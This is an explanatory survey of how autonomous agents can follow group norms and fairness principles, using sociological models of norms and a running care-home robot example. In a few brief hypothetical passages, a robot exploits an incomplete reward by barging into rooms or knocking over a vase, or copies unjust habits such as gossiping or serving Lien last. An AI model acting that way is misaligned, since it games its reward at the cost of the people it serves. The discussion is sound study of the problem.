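# Aligning autonomous agents with human values through sociological models of norms and fairness principles

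## What does it mean for an agent to follow norms and be fair?

An autonomous agent is a computer program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step. People who live or work alongside such an agent expect it to complete its tasks, follow their group's norms and treat them fairly. Norms are standards of behaviour that a group shares, and breaking them tends to bring some penalty. Most of these expectations are unwritten, they vary from group to group, and some are unjust. One line of research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to) tries to build norms and fairness into how agents choose their actions, using models of norms from sociology and related fields and criteria of fairness from economics and political philosophy.

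Suppose that a service robot in a care home fetches things, brings tea and goes on walks with three residents. Mohammed has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the house forbids. Ruth dislikes surprises and always sits in the armchair by the window, which nobody else takes. Lien speaks little of the language of the house, and staff and residents have got into the habit of serving her last. Only the smoking ban is written down. Mohammed comes from *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), where he asks a robot to help him relax by fetching a bag that may contain cigarettes. Ruth and Lien are invented, and were added because serving only one person raises few questions of fairness.

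### Agents, rewards and policies

A *state* is the situation as the agent perceives it. For example, the robot is outside Ruth's room with a tray in its hands, and the door is shut. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, such as knocking, waiting or going in. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy by trial and error. As Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out, it looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

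R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects that estimate after every step. In principle the agent needs no idea of what a door or a resident is. It needs only the numbers.

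*The Shadow Self* (2026) describes a language-model agent as one that uses a pretrained language model to reason and make decisions, usually joined to a memory and to outside tools such as search engines or databases. *ASTELD* (2026) calls such a system autonomous only if it keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, uses tools to carry them out, and can act without human approval of every step. An ordinary chatbot lacks the tools and the lasting memory. If a language model ran the care-home robot, its policy would be its tendency to produce one next step rather than another, given the requests, notes and sensor readings available to it. Developers often use rewards to train such a model, but in daily use a written instruction ("help the residents with whatever they ask for") largely fills the role that a reward fills for the other kind of agent.

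### What a task reward leaves out

Suppose the designers give the robot 1 point for each tray it delivers and nothing for anything else, with γ = 0.9. If the robot walks straight into Ruth's room, it collects the full point. If it knocks and waits, the point comes two steps later and is worth only 0.9² = 0.81. The designers didn't tell the robot to be rude, but the best policy under this reward is to barge in, because knocking takes time and earns no points.

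A designer who notices this can deduct points for entering without knocking, and any deduction above 0.19 makes the robot knock. But if Ruth falls, the robot will still stand outside her door knocking. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but will then have to consider residents who are deaf and trays that arrive during a family visit.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are normally incomplete, even when engineers are careful. They compare a reward to an employment contract. Economists and lawyers have long held that nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court could not verify some of the terms. Contracts still work because people read unwritten terms into them. In the paper's main example, taken from earlier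 work on AI accidents, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract does not mention vases, because she can foresee being charged for the breakage, getting a bad reputation or being embarrassed.

A blanket rule such as "change as little as possible" would not solve the robot's problem. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent must be able to predict whatever the community around it would penalise, and that giving it a fixed list of norms is as hopeless as trying to write a complete contract.

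This argument relies on an analogy with a weakness that its proponents acknowledge. The worker minds losing her job and feels shame, but a robot does neither, so someone has to program it to count predicted disapproval against an action. The argument also predates today's language-model agents. A model trained on much of what people have written will probably avoid breaking the vase without being told, because people have written plenty about broken vases, but it can't have learned from that text that the armchair by the window is Ruth's.

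### Norms, sanctions and values

*NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions and not by physical constraints or the agent's own task. The armchair fits this definition. Nothing physically stops the robot from offering the chair to a visitor, and it would lose no points on its task for doing so, but the people in the room would go quiet, which is a sanction. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add in *Reading the Room* that these classifications cover almost everything people do. Residents' permission to read whatever books they like is as much a norm as the ban on smoking.

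A *sanction* is any response that makes a behaviour more or less rewarding, including thanks and praise as well as punishment. Some sanctions are formal, like a court's award of damages, but many more are informal, like criticism or exclusion. People also sanction themselves through guilt and shame. Sanctions are hard for a learner to interpret because they give little information about what prompted them. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and the withdrawal of cooperation among the usual forms, and none of these identifies the rule that somebody broke. If Ruth stops speaking to the robot after breakfast, the robot can infer that it did something wrong, but not whether the problem was the chair, the early hour or the volume of its voice.

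A *value* is more abstract than a norm. It is an aim, such as privacy or equality, by which people judge actions and norms. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and care about for more than what they help to obtain. Most people would defend the norm of knocking by citing the value of privacy. Many norms can serve one value, and some norms, perhaps including the one about the armchair, serve no value that anyone could name.

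Values also conflict, and which one takes priority depends on the situation. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a visually impaired man whose software agent takes pictures of his surroundings and shares them with friends while he travels. On these trips he ranks safety above privacy. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent has no reason to give up his privacy. An agent with a fixed ranking of the two values would make the wrong choice in one of these situations.

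Norms need to be distinguished from laws and conventions. A *law* is a standard that an official body sets and enforces, and it can conflict with the norms around it. For example, a confidentiality law may forbid staff to discuss a diagnosis in the corridor even though everyone still does. A *convention* is a pattern that people follow because others follow it and matching them is convenient, such as keeping to the right in that same corridor. Someone who keeps to the left will get bumped into but won't, at first, be blamed. Conventions easily become norms, and theories of why norms hold disagree about where the boundary between them lies.

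The corridor example also shows why watching what people do is not enough to learn norms. Staff gossip there about residents' health, though most would say they shouldn't. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others in the group do, and a *normative expectation* is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A robot that learned how to behave from recordings of the staff would form only empirical expectations, and would gossip too. A robot that learned from expressions of approval would avoid that mistake, but it could still learn to do something wrong if the whole group approved of it.

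### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Fairness can concern how benefits are distributed. Suppose the robot has a free hour each afternoon. An errand for Mohammed or Ruth takes 10 minutes, and a walk with Lien takes 40. If the robot runs three errands each for Mohammed and Ruth, it completes six requests, but Lien gets nothing. If it runs one errand for each of them and takes Lien for her walk, it completes only three requests, but everyone gets one. Murukannaiah and colleagues call a system utilitarian if its designers want the largest total benefit regardless of disparities, and egalitarian if they want to minimise disparities in how far people get what they prefer. If each completed request counts as one unit of benefit, the utilitarian robot runs six errands and the egalitarian robot takes the walk. This way of counting is open to dispute, because a walk may matter far more to Lien than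 a third errand does to Ruth. In that case, the utilitarian robot might also take the walk.

Fairness can also concern how a decision is made. The residents might draw lots for the hour, take turns, or agree on a rule together. Any of these could leave Lien without a walk on a particular Tuesday, but she might accept that because she had the same chance or say as the others. Conversely, a manager could impose an equal timetable that no resident may question. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that because people hold different and reasonable moral views, the central task for AI as a whole is to find a fair process for choosing the principles that AI systems follow, rather than to discover the one true moral theory and install it.

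### Three meanings of alignment

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They found that some papers didn't define "alignment" and that the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow. Three meanings of the word matter here.

An agent may be aligned in the sense that it acts on its user's wishes. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on this case, with a single human operator. Even with one user, it is unclear what the agent should align with. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, preferences if they were rational and informed, and interests. Mohammed's instruction is to fetch the bag, but he may intend to smoke. His interest is hard to determine because cigarettes may worsen his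 breathing and, as Paster and colleagues point out, a refusal may worsen his depression.

Their own proposal is a robot that infers what Mohammed wants and checks the request against standing objectives such as his health. If the two conflict, it politely declines and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. They acknowledge three limits. The robot may guess wrong, since the bag might contain a phone. The design assumes that Mohammed shares the aim of protecting his health, but he might prefer to smoke if the choice were fully his. It also offers no guidance for cases where several users' aims conflict, as they ordinarily do in a care home.

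In a second sense, an aligned agent follows a group's norms, such as the smoking ban, which applies whatever Mohammed wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a separate research problem from learning preferences, because a norm is a durable pattern in a group's behaviour and cannot be reduced to any one member's preferences. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) draws a similar distinction between direct alignment, with the goals of an AI system's operator, and social alignment, with the broader goals of society, which include those of everyone the system affects. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a group can enforce norms that harm outsiders or some of its own members, but both include people other than the user. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) forecasts that if agents that don't recognise norms take over roles people used to fill, they may weaken the informal understandings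 on which social order depends. It is easy to imagine this happening in the care home.

In the third and most demanding sense, the agent has to meet a moral standard that the group itself may fail. Suppose a robot serves Lien last, as the staff expect and as everyone else does. Nobody shows disapproval, except perhaps Lien, who lacks the words to complain. The robot follows norms in the second sense and arguably, if the staff count as its users, in the first. Gabriel's last candidate for the target of alignment, values, is meant for such cases because it requires the agent to do what it morally ought to do. He grants that in practice the agent can only follow somebody's beliefs about value, which leaves open whose beliefs it should follow. He also insists that what people already do and think does not by itself settle what is right.

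### A short history

Most of the ideas came from two older fields, normative multi-agent systems and machine ethics. Researchers in the first treated software agents as members of a society whose norms were either written in a formal logic as obligations, permissions and prohibitions or emerged as patterns when agents met repeatedly. Researchers in machine ethics asked how a single machine could make moral decisions. In an early and much-cited review, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted the answers into top-down methods, which start from stated principles, bottom-up methods, which learn from data or experience, and hybrids of the two. Alcaraz describes a trade-off that still holds between top-down systems, which are transparent but struggle in large and uncertain environments, and bottom-up systems, which cope with those environments but give no guarantee about what they have learned.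 In 2020, Murukannaiah and colleagues criticized AI ethics for focusing on single agents, such as a car in a hypothetical crash or a biased algorithm, when ethics inherently involves several parties with claims on one another.

McKinlay and colleagues' count shows that the literature on value alignment specifically took off around 2015. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* notes that for some years self-contained reinforcement-learning agents looked like the most promising route to capable agents, so many experiments on norms and fairness use such agents in small simulated worlds. Language-model agents changed the problem because they start with broad knowledge of human norms, which makes it harder to find out what a particular group currently enforces than to learn norms in general. Wynn and colleagues argue that the standard training methods do not address this difficulty, because they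 fit a model to individuals, or to an aggregate of individuals, rather than to the dynamics of a group. The two kinds of agent learn so differently that a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

For either kind, the care home would want to know two things before it let the robot in. The first is how norms and fairness enter the robot's choice, whether through a written rule, a term in its reward, or something it infers from Ruth's silences. The second is how anyone could tell that they had, since a robot that serves Lien last looks well behaved to almost everybody in the house.

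## Which sociological accounts of norms can an agent use?

Before the robot can take a norm into account, its designers have to decide whether it should look for what people punish, what they expect of one another, what a stated rule requires, what someone in its position would normally do, or what would seem out of character. Social scientists have built a theory around each of these that is precise enough to guide the design of an agent. On an ordinary afternoon in the care home, all five theories would lead the robot to act in much the same way. They would lead it to act differently when nobody is watching, when everyone else breaks the norm, and when its own role changes.

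### Norms as coordinated punishment

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) uses a mathematical model to explain how a community can have law without police if ordinary people do all the enforcing. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) places that model in a wider theory. In this theory, a social norm is a community's evaluation of a behaviour as good or bad, which any representative member is expected to share. A *normative social order* is a stable state in which people's conduct follows these evaluations because members punish the same behaviours and therefore avoid them. A *classification institution* tells members which behaviours those are. Hadfield and Weingast reserve the term for an identifiable person or organisation, such as a court, but later work extends it to custom.

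Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply, but Hadfield and Weingast ask why people punish those who don't. Suppose a visitor sits in Ruth's armchair and Mohammed stops talking to him. This is third-party punishment, because Mohammed lost nothing by the visitor's mistake and gives up a pleasant conversation to punish it. If the residents reliably do this, even a selfish visitor will choose another chair, so explaining punishment also explains compliance. Hadfield and Weingast object that other theories don't explain why people punish. Some assume a government strong enough to impose penalties, so they don't apply in places without one. Others assume that people naturally like fairness or obeying the law, without explaining why.

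In the model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to a buyer, the price is 6, and it costs the seller 3 to deliver properly. Occasionally the seller can save that 3 by delivering something worthless to one of the buyers. A buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period. If the seller values next period's profits at 0.9 of this period's, a boycott by one buyer costs it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is less than the 3 it saved. A boycott by both costs it 5.4, so the buyers can deter cheating only if they act together.

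They face two difficulties. Each has a private view of what counts as cheating, which the others cannot see, so they need a public classification to act on. Each also gives up a period's profit by boycotting, even when the seller cheated only the other buyer. If a buyer is sure that the other will join in, the boycott is worth its cost when

G ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × θrV

G is the profit that the buyer gives up, δ is the discount factor, V is the value of a delivery, and θ is the chance in each period that an undeterred seller would wrong this buyer. The share of those wrongs that the classification institution also counts as wrongs is r. If θ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, G is 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 and the right-hand side is 18r, so the buyer will take part if r is at least one ninth. If δ is 0.6, r has to be at least two thirds. Patient people will therefore enforce a public standard that fits their own views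 rather badly, because the alternative is no deterrence. The standard may even include provisions that benefit no one, which later work calls silly rules.

This still doesn't explain why a buyer would boycott a seller who has already cheated, since the damage is done. Hadfield and Weingast answer that she boycotts to keep the arrangement going, by signalling that the public standard still suits her. The others can't see whether it does, so if she fails to boycott, they infer that it doesn't, and deterrence collapses.

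The signal is powerful because there are only two buyers and both are indispensable. In a home with forty residents, one person's failure to snub a visitor would reveal very little, and the motive to punish would be weaker. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can hold together, but they don't explain how one begins. They also cite experiments in which people punish bad behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off. Their model leaves out this taste for punishing, which may help sustain order in real groups.

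A buyer who is considering a boycott has to predict how the institution will classify conduct in future, and has to trust that everyone else is making the same prediction. From this Hadfield and Weingast derive a set of "legal attributes" that an institution needs if it is to coordinate punishment. Suppose that a residents' committee in the care home decides who may use the television room:

- Its decisions have to be public, clear and free of contradiction, and someone must have the last word on doubtful cases. Otherwise one resident will scold a person whom another thinks is in the right. Medieval Iceland had an official called the Law Speaker for this purpose.
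- They have to be stable. Nobody will pay the cost of enforcing a rota that may be gone next week.
- They have to be general, apply to future conduct, and match the reasons already given, so that residents can work out the answer to a case that the committee has not yet heard.
- The reasoning has to be impersonal and neutral, because a decision that depends on who is in the chair is hard to predict.
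- The process has to be open. A resident with poor hearing may need the room at an hour that the committee never thought about, and she will support the system only if she can put her case.

Hadfield and Weingast add universality, which means that the classifications have to serve everyone whose help is needed for punishment. Despite the name, this may not include everyone affected. If two members of an elite can deter the seller alone, the model doesn't require the institution to protect a peasant who also buys from the seller. Lien is in the peasant's position. The others can enforce the seating and the television rota without her, so an order that ignores her interests can be stable. The legal attributes therefore explain why an order lasts but don't establish whether it is just.

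A robot built on this account would record which behaviours draw a response from people they did not harm, who settles doubtful cases, and what that person or body has decided so far. It would not need a capacity for shame or kindness, because the buyers in the model have neither. Its designers would also have to decide whether it should punish. This kind of order depends on people enforcing it, so a robot that keeps chatting to the visitor in Ruth's chair weakens the sanction.

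### Norms as expectations

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri starts from the person deciding whether to comply. She defines a norm as a rule that enough people in a group know about and would prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people these beliefs are sufficient because they regard the others' expectations as legitimate. Others also need to think that someone might sanction them. Bicchieri holds that some norms have no enforcement at all.

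Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist while nobody follows it. If every member of staff would stop gossiping in the corridor provided the others did, the home has a dormant norm against gossip. People may also act to avoid triggering a norm. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have found almost none, although the norm explained much of what the Ik did. An observer can also overestimate support for a norm by looking only at compliance. Bicchieri describes how women may all wear a veil that most of them dislike, because each one takes the others' compliance as evidence of religious conviction.

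Her formal model changes a person's payoff when a norm applies. In simplified notation,

Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢL

where πᵢ is what person i gets in material terms, L is the largest loss that anyone's breach of the norm causes to someone else, and kᵢ is i's sensitivity to the norm, which is zero or more. Grose and Paternotte describe the function in the same way: it adjusts every player's utility according to the highest loss that anyone's deviation causes.

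Suppose an agent divides 10 units between itself and another person, and the norm is an equal split. If it keeps 8, the other person gets 2 instead of 5, a loss of 3. Keeping 8 is therefore worth 8 − 3k to the agent, where k is the weight it gives to that loss. An equal split is worth 5, because it doesn't break the norm. The agent complies if 5 > 8 − 3k, which means k > 1. The threshold is the same for keeping 6 or 10, since each extra unit the agent keeps is one the other person loses. An agent with k = 0.9 would take everything, and one with k = 1.1 would share equally. Real people also choose amounts in between, so a designer should treat this formula as a first approximation.

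The same function can produce refusals. If the other person can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, accepting 2 is worth 2 − 3k to her and rejecting it is worth 0. She will reject the offer if her own k is above two thirds.

Bicchieri also discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. In her example, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Without a norm, each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. With a norm of cooperation, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 − 3k, which is less than 3 for anyone whose k is above one third. But mutual defection remains stable, because the norm doesn't affect the choice of someone who expects the other person to defect. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, where each person's best choice depends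 on what they expect the other to do.

So a high k does not guarantee that an agent is reliable. An agent with k = 5 would still keep 8 if it believed that nobody in the group shared equally. Experiments suggest that people behave somewhat like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao in which participants divided money after learning what earlier participants had done, what those participants thought people ought to do, or both. Both kinds of information changed participants' choices when they agreed, but only the information about behaviour did when they conflicted.

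People also take advantage of being hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which a proposer could offer to split $10 equally, offer to keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants thought the equal split and the coin were both fair. Proposers chose the coin more often when recipients could see whether they had used it than in the other conditions. When recipients could not tell a coin flip from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose to keep $8.

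A robot built on this account must separately estimate, for each norm and each group, how many people follow the norm and how many think others should. It can make the first estimate by watching what people do. For the second, it has to ask people or watch how they react, and people may misreport what they think. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber reduced this problem by asking participants to rate how appropriate an action was and paying them if they matched the most common answer. This gave participants a reason to report the shared view rather than their own opinion.

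The account was meant to explain people. A robot that followed it would be free to gossip because the staff do, even if it knew they disapproved. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral ones, which in principle require commitment regardless of what other people do. A designer could treat confidentiality as a moral norm and make the robot follow it unconditionally. But the designer would then be deciding which norms are moral, and that decision cannot be derived from the theory of social norms.

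### Norms as sentences

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom were interested in how to compare the rules that different communities live by. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), they break each rule into up to five parts. The *attributes* are the people to whom it applies. The *deontic* is a word such as "must", "must not" or "may". The *aim* is the action or outcome in question, the *conditions* are when and where the statement holds, and the *or else* is the penalty for a breach. Three practices in the care home look like this:

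| Practice | Attributes | Deontic | Aim | Conditions | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | Residents | must not | smoke | inside the building | the manager takes their cigarettes |
| Ruth's armchair | Everyone but Ruth | must not | sit in the chair by the window | at any time | (none) |
| Serving order | Staff | (none) | serve Lien last | at meals | (none) |

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule, one missing only the "or else" a norm, and one missing both the "or else" and the deontic a shared strategy. Their use of "norm" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers the smoking ban. An "or else" must be a penalty the group has settled on, and other rules or norms must give somebody the job of watching for breaches and applying it, so the silence that greets a visitor in Ruth's chair doesn't count.

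Crawford and Ostrom add "delta parameters" to a person's payoffs to represent the extra benefits and costs of obeying or breaking a prescription. Some are internal, such as pride or guilt, and others are social, such as a better or worse reputation. A person complies when these additions, together with any formal penalty, outweigh what she would gain by breaking the prescription. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar does not specify how large the delta parameters are.

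It is useful to an agent mainly because it forces whoever writes down a norm to be specific. In the case of Mohammed's bag, the ban applies to residents and its aim is smoking, so a robot that fetches cigarettes has not broken it as written. If the manager wants to forbid that too, she needs another sentence. In the case of the serving order, if the staff follow it only out of habit, the deontic is missing and the robot can serve Lien first without breaching anything. If they would correct a new colleague who started with her, the sentence contains a "must". Recordings of mealtimes would look the same in both cases until somebody served Lien first.

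If a robot stores its norms in this form, the manager and the residents can read and correct them, which is harder with the other accounts. But someone has to write the sentences, and the grammar doesn't help with norms that nobody has put into words.

### Matching a role to a situation

James March and Johan Olsen, who studied organisations and politics, doubted that people usually work out the costs and benefits of following a rule. *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989) contrasts two ways of deciding. Under a logic of consequences, a person asks which action will get her what she wants. Under a logic of appropriateness, she asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. A norm, on this view, links a role and a type of situation to an action. A nurse who finds a resident on the floor calls for help because that is what nurses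 do. She may also fear losing her job, but March and Olsen would not expect her to consider that first.

Bicchieri allows for something similar. She distinguishes deliberate decisions from a faster route in which cues in the situation bring a default rule to mind, and she stresses how often people comply without thinking. In her theory, though, the expectations remain in the background, and people notice them when they are not met. March and Olsen explain behavior mainly by the role itself.

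Their account was hard to program for a long time because it has no central equation. Language models changed that, because they can complete a sentence such as "a person like me, in a situation like this, would…". In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues build on this by proposing that people also decide by completing patterns. In their theory, the brain assembles a description of the present situation from perception and memory, and a network trained by experience fills in what comes next. Some norms enter the description as explicit statements that a person can recall and discuss, while others exist only as habits of the network. Sanctions shape both kinds, since approval and disapproval teach people which completions their community accepts.

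Leibo and colleagues conclude that no single standard of good behaviour fits every use of generative AI. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service representative. Developers working with the same ideas have built March and Olsen's three questions into Concordia, a library for simulating groups of language-model agents. An agent can put the questions to its language model in turn and base its next action on the answers. This shows that the procedure runs, but not that the answers match what a particular community would accept.

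The care-home robot would need descriptions of its role and the situation, and a large store of precedents, most of which a language model already has in its weights. The role is the difficult part, because there is no long tradition of care-home robots from which to learn what "a robot like me" does. If Mohammed asks for his bag, a waiter fetches it, a nurse asks what is in it, and a friend might do either. Whoever writes the role description therefore settles much of the robot's behaviour in advance, perhaps without noticing. The precedents have a similar problem, because if the staff always serve Lien last, the most natural way to continue the pattern is to serve her last again.

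### Keeping people in character

Affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise developed from the 1970s onwards, uses the feelings that a culture attaches to identities and actions instead of a list of norms. Researchers ask people to rate words such as "nurse", "patient" and "comfort" on three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to powerful) and activity (quiet to lively). The average ratings are the *fundamental sentiments*. An event creates temporary impressions, or *transient sentiments*, of everyone and everything involved. A nurse who insults a patient, for example, seems less good than nurses in general. Equations fitted to people's ratings of many such events predict these impressions.

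The gap between the two sets of sentiments is called *deflection*. For an event in which an actor does something to another person, there are three elements and three ratings for each, so

D = Σ (fⱼ − τⱼ)², summed over the nine ratings j

where f is a fundamental sentiment and τ the corresponding transient one. Some versions give the nine terms different weights. Suppose that people rate "nurse" at 2.5 for evaluation, 1.5 for potency and 0.5 for activity, and that a nurse who ignores a patient comes across as −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The nurse's share of the deflection is 3² + 1² + 0² = 10. If she greets the patient and comes across as 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, her share is only 0.25. (These ratings are invented.) According to the theory, people choose actions that keep deflection low, and after an event that raises it they try to repair the damage. The nurse may apologise. If she doesn't, the patient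 may decide that she is really a bully, which makes the event consistent again.

In this account, people follow norms as a by-product of acting in character. Others expect a nurse to comfort patients because comforting fits the shared meaning of "nurse", and the nurse complies because acting out of character is uncomfortable.

The original theory assumes that everyone knows who is who. Jesse Hoey, Tobias Schröder and Areej Alhothali removed this assumption in *Affect Control Processes* (2016), which presents an agent model called BayesACT. The agent holds a probability distribution over its own identity and the other person's, and updates it as they interact. Sentiments that would make recent events inconsistent become less probable. In simplified form, the weight that the agent gives to a set of sentiments is proportional to

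e^(−D/α)

where α sets how much inconsistency it tolerates. If Mohammed gives the robot curt orders, the robot shifts its belief towards the view that he sees it as a servant. It then plans several steps ahead, looking for actions that combine low expected deflection with progress on its task. Hoey and his co-authors demonstrated the model in simulations, in an exam-practice tutor, and in an assistive device for people with a cognitive disability. The aim was to make interaction sensitive to people's feelings, which is related to keeping a group's norms but is not the same thing.

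To use this account, the robot needs a dictionary of sentiments from the right culture, the equations for impressions, and a running estimate of the identities involved. With the dictionary, it can act sensibly in many situations that no rule covers. The dictionary would be useless for Ruth's armchair, because people in a culture share no general feeling about who sits by that particular window. The theory also poses a risk to Lien, because it describes people as confirming whatever meanings their culture holds, including unflattering ones. If the dictionary rates "foreigner" as weaker and less good than "resident", an agent that sees Lien as a foreigner may calculate that treating her coolly produces little deflection.

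### Where the accounts part ways

Suppose first that there are no sanctions, for instance because the robot works alone at night. An account based on punishment then gives it no reason to comply. People, however, often follow norms even when they are completely anonymous and run almost no risk of being caught, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A robot could also misinterpret a lack of sanctions. When punishment deters well, nobody breaks the norm and nobody has to punish, so a week without sanctions may mean either that the norm is no longer in force or that everyone is following it.

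If most people break a norm, Bicchieri expects conditional followers to stop following it, and her experiment with Xiao is consistent with this. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, whether people still punish breaches matters more than how many there are. A norm written as a statement in the grammar of institutions does not change when people break it, and identities keep their cultural meaning for some time after individuals stop living up to them.

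Changes of role favour the accounts that put identity first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how easily people pick up new norms when they go from student to faculty member or from single to married. Expectations can explain this too, because other people start to expect different things of them. Suppose the care home's manager lets the robot hand out medicines as well as tea. The table compares what each account, used alone, would lead the robot to do in this case and the other two.

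| Account | Sanctions vanish for good | Most people break the norm | The robot moves from serving tea to handing out medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated punishment | It stops complying when a breach pays | It complies only if people still punish breaches | It changes only where the group classifies the new role's behaviour differently |
| Expectations | It complies if it treats others' expectations as legitimate, and stops if it needed the threat | It stops complying | It changes once it believes that people follow and expect different norms for the new role |
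| Grammar of institutions | The "must" remains, but there is less to lose by a breach | The sentence is unchanged, though the cost to its reputation may fall | It falls under a different set of sentences at once |
| Appropriateness | It carries on as its role suggests | It carries on until enough new precedents build up | It changes as soon as it describes its role differently |
| Affect control | It carries on, because a breach would still be out of character | It carries on while the cultural meanings last, and may see the offenders in a new light | It changes as soon as it takes on the new identity |

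## How can an agent act on norms that are written down?

Crawford and Ostrom's grammar can express a care home's norms as structured sentences. To act on them, the robot still has to recognise when a norm applies, work out which of its movements would break it, and choose what to do when another norm requires the opposite. Experiments on these problems have mostly used reinforcement-learning agents in small simulated worlds, not language models.

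### From a sentence to a rule

In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, O(p) means p is obligatory, F(p) means p is forbidden, and P(p) means p is permitted. Forbidding p is the same as requiring not-p, and in the basic version p is permitted whenever no norm forbids it. A condition goes after a bar, so O(p | q) means p is obligatory when q holds.

Few real norms are that simple. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a red light, where drivers must not proceed but may turn right if it is safe. To treat the permission as an exception to the ban, a program needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "unsafe", such as moving within a metre of another object.

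"Counts-as" statements, or *constitutive norms*, connect the words in a norm to things that an agent can sense or do. Without them, an agent can miss a breach. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a norm that forbids violating patients' privacy. An agent can't infer that somebody who opens file X has breached this norm unless it also has a statement that opening file X counts as violating privacy.

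Now suppose that the care-home manager writes down two norms about closed doors:

- **Knocking:** F(enter | no answer). The robot must not enter a room if nobody has answered its knock.
- **Falls:** O(enter | fall). The robot must enter if a resident has fallen.

She adds that a thud followed by silence counts as a fall. The robot knocks at Ruth's door, hears a thud and gets no answer, so both norms apply and they conflict. Neufeld uses *defeasible* deontic logic, in which a rule can hold in general and still give way to another. To derive a duty to enter, a program finds a rule that requires entering and whose condition holds, then checks that a higher-priority rule beats every applicable rule against entering. A person has to supply these priorities. If the manager has ranked falls above knocking, the program concludes that the robot must go in. If she hasn't ranked them, each rule blocks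 the other and neither duty follows. If she had ranked knocking higher, the program would have concluded just as validly that the robot must stay out, leaving Ruth on the floor.

Alcaraz explains that one can treat the emergency as an exception to the knocking norm, so that the robot didn't breach it, or say that the norm still applied and the robot broke it for a good reason. The choice matters if the manager has also written "if you enter unanswered in breach of the knocking norm, apologise", because the robot must then apologise only if it broke the norm. A duty like this, which arises when another duty has been violated, is called a *contrary-to-duty obligation*.

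### A filter, a cost or a supervisor

Designers can apply written norms to an agent in at least three ways. A filter removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. A penalty leaves every action available but deducts points for breaking a norm. A supervisor is a separate program that uses the norms to reason about each action the agent might take, then blocks, scores or allows it.

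The three behave differently when every available action breaks a norm. Suppose it is one o'clock, Ruth hasn't answered, and this time there was no thud. Under the house rules, every resident must also have lunch by one, and food can't be left unattended in the corridor. If the robot goes in, it breaks the knocking norm. If it waits, Ruth's lunch is late. If it leaves the tray outside, it breaks both the corridor norm and the lunch norm, because Ruth still doesn't have her lunch.

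| Place | When some action complies | When every action breaks a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The agent chooses among the compliant actions | No action is left, so the designer has to provide a fallback |
| Cost in the reward | The agent complies if the penalty outweighs the gain from a breach | The agent takes the action with the best total of reward and penalties |
| Supervisor | The supervisor lets compliant actions through | The supervisor scores the breaches and recommends the least bad action |

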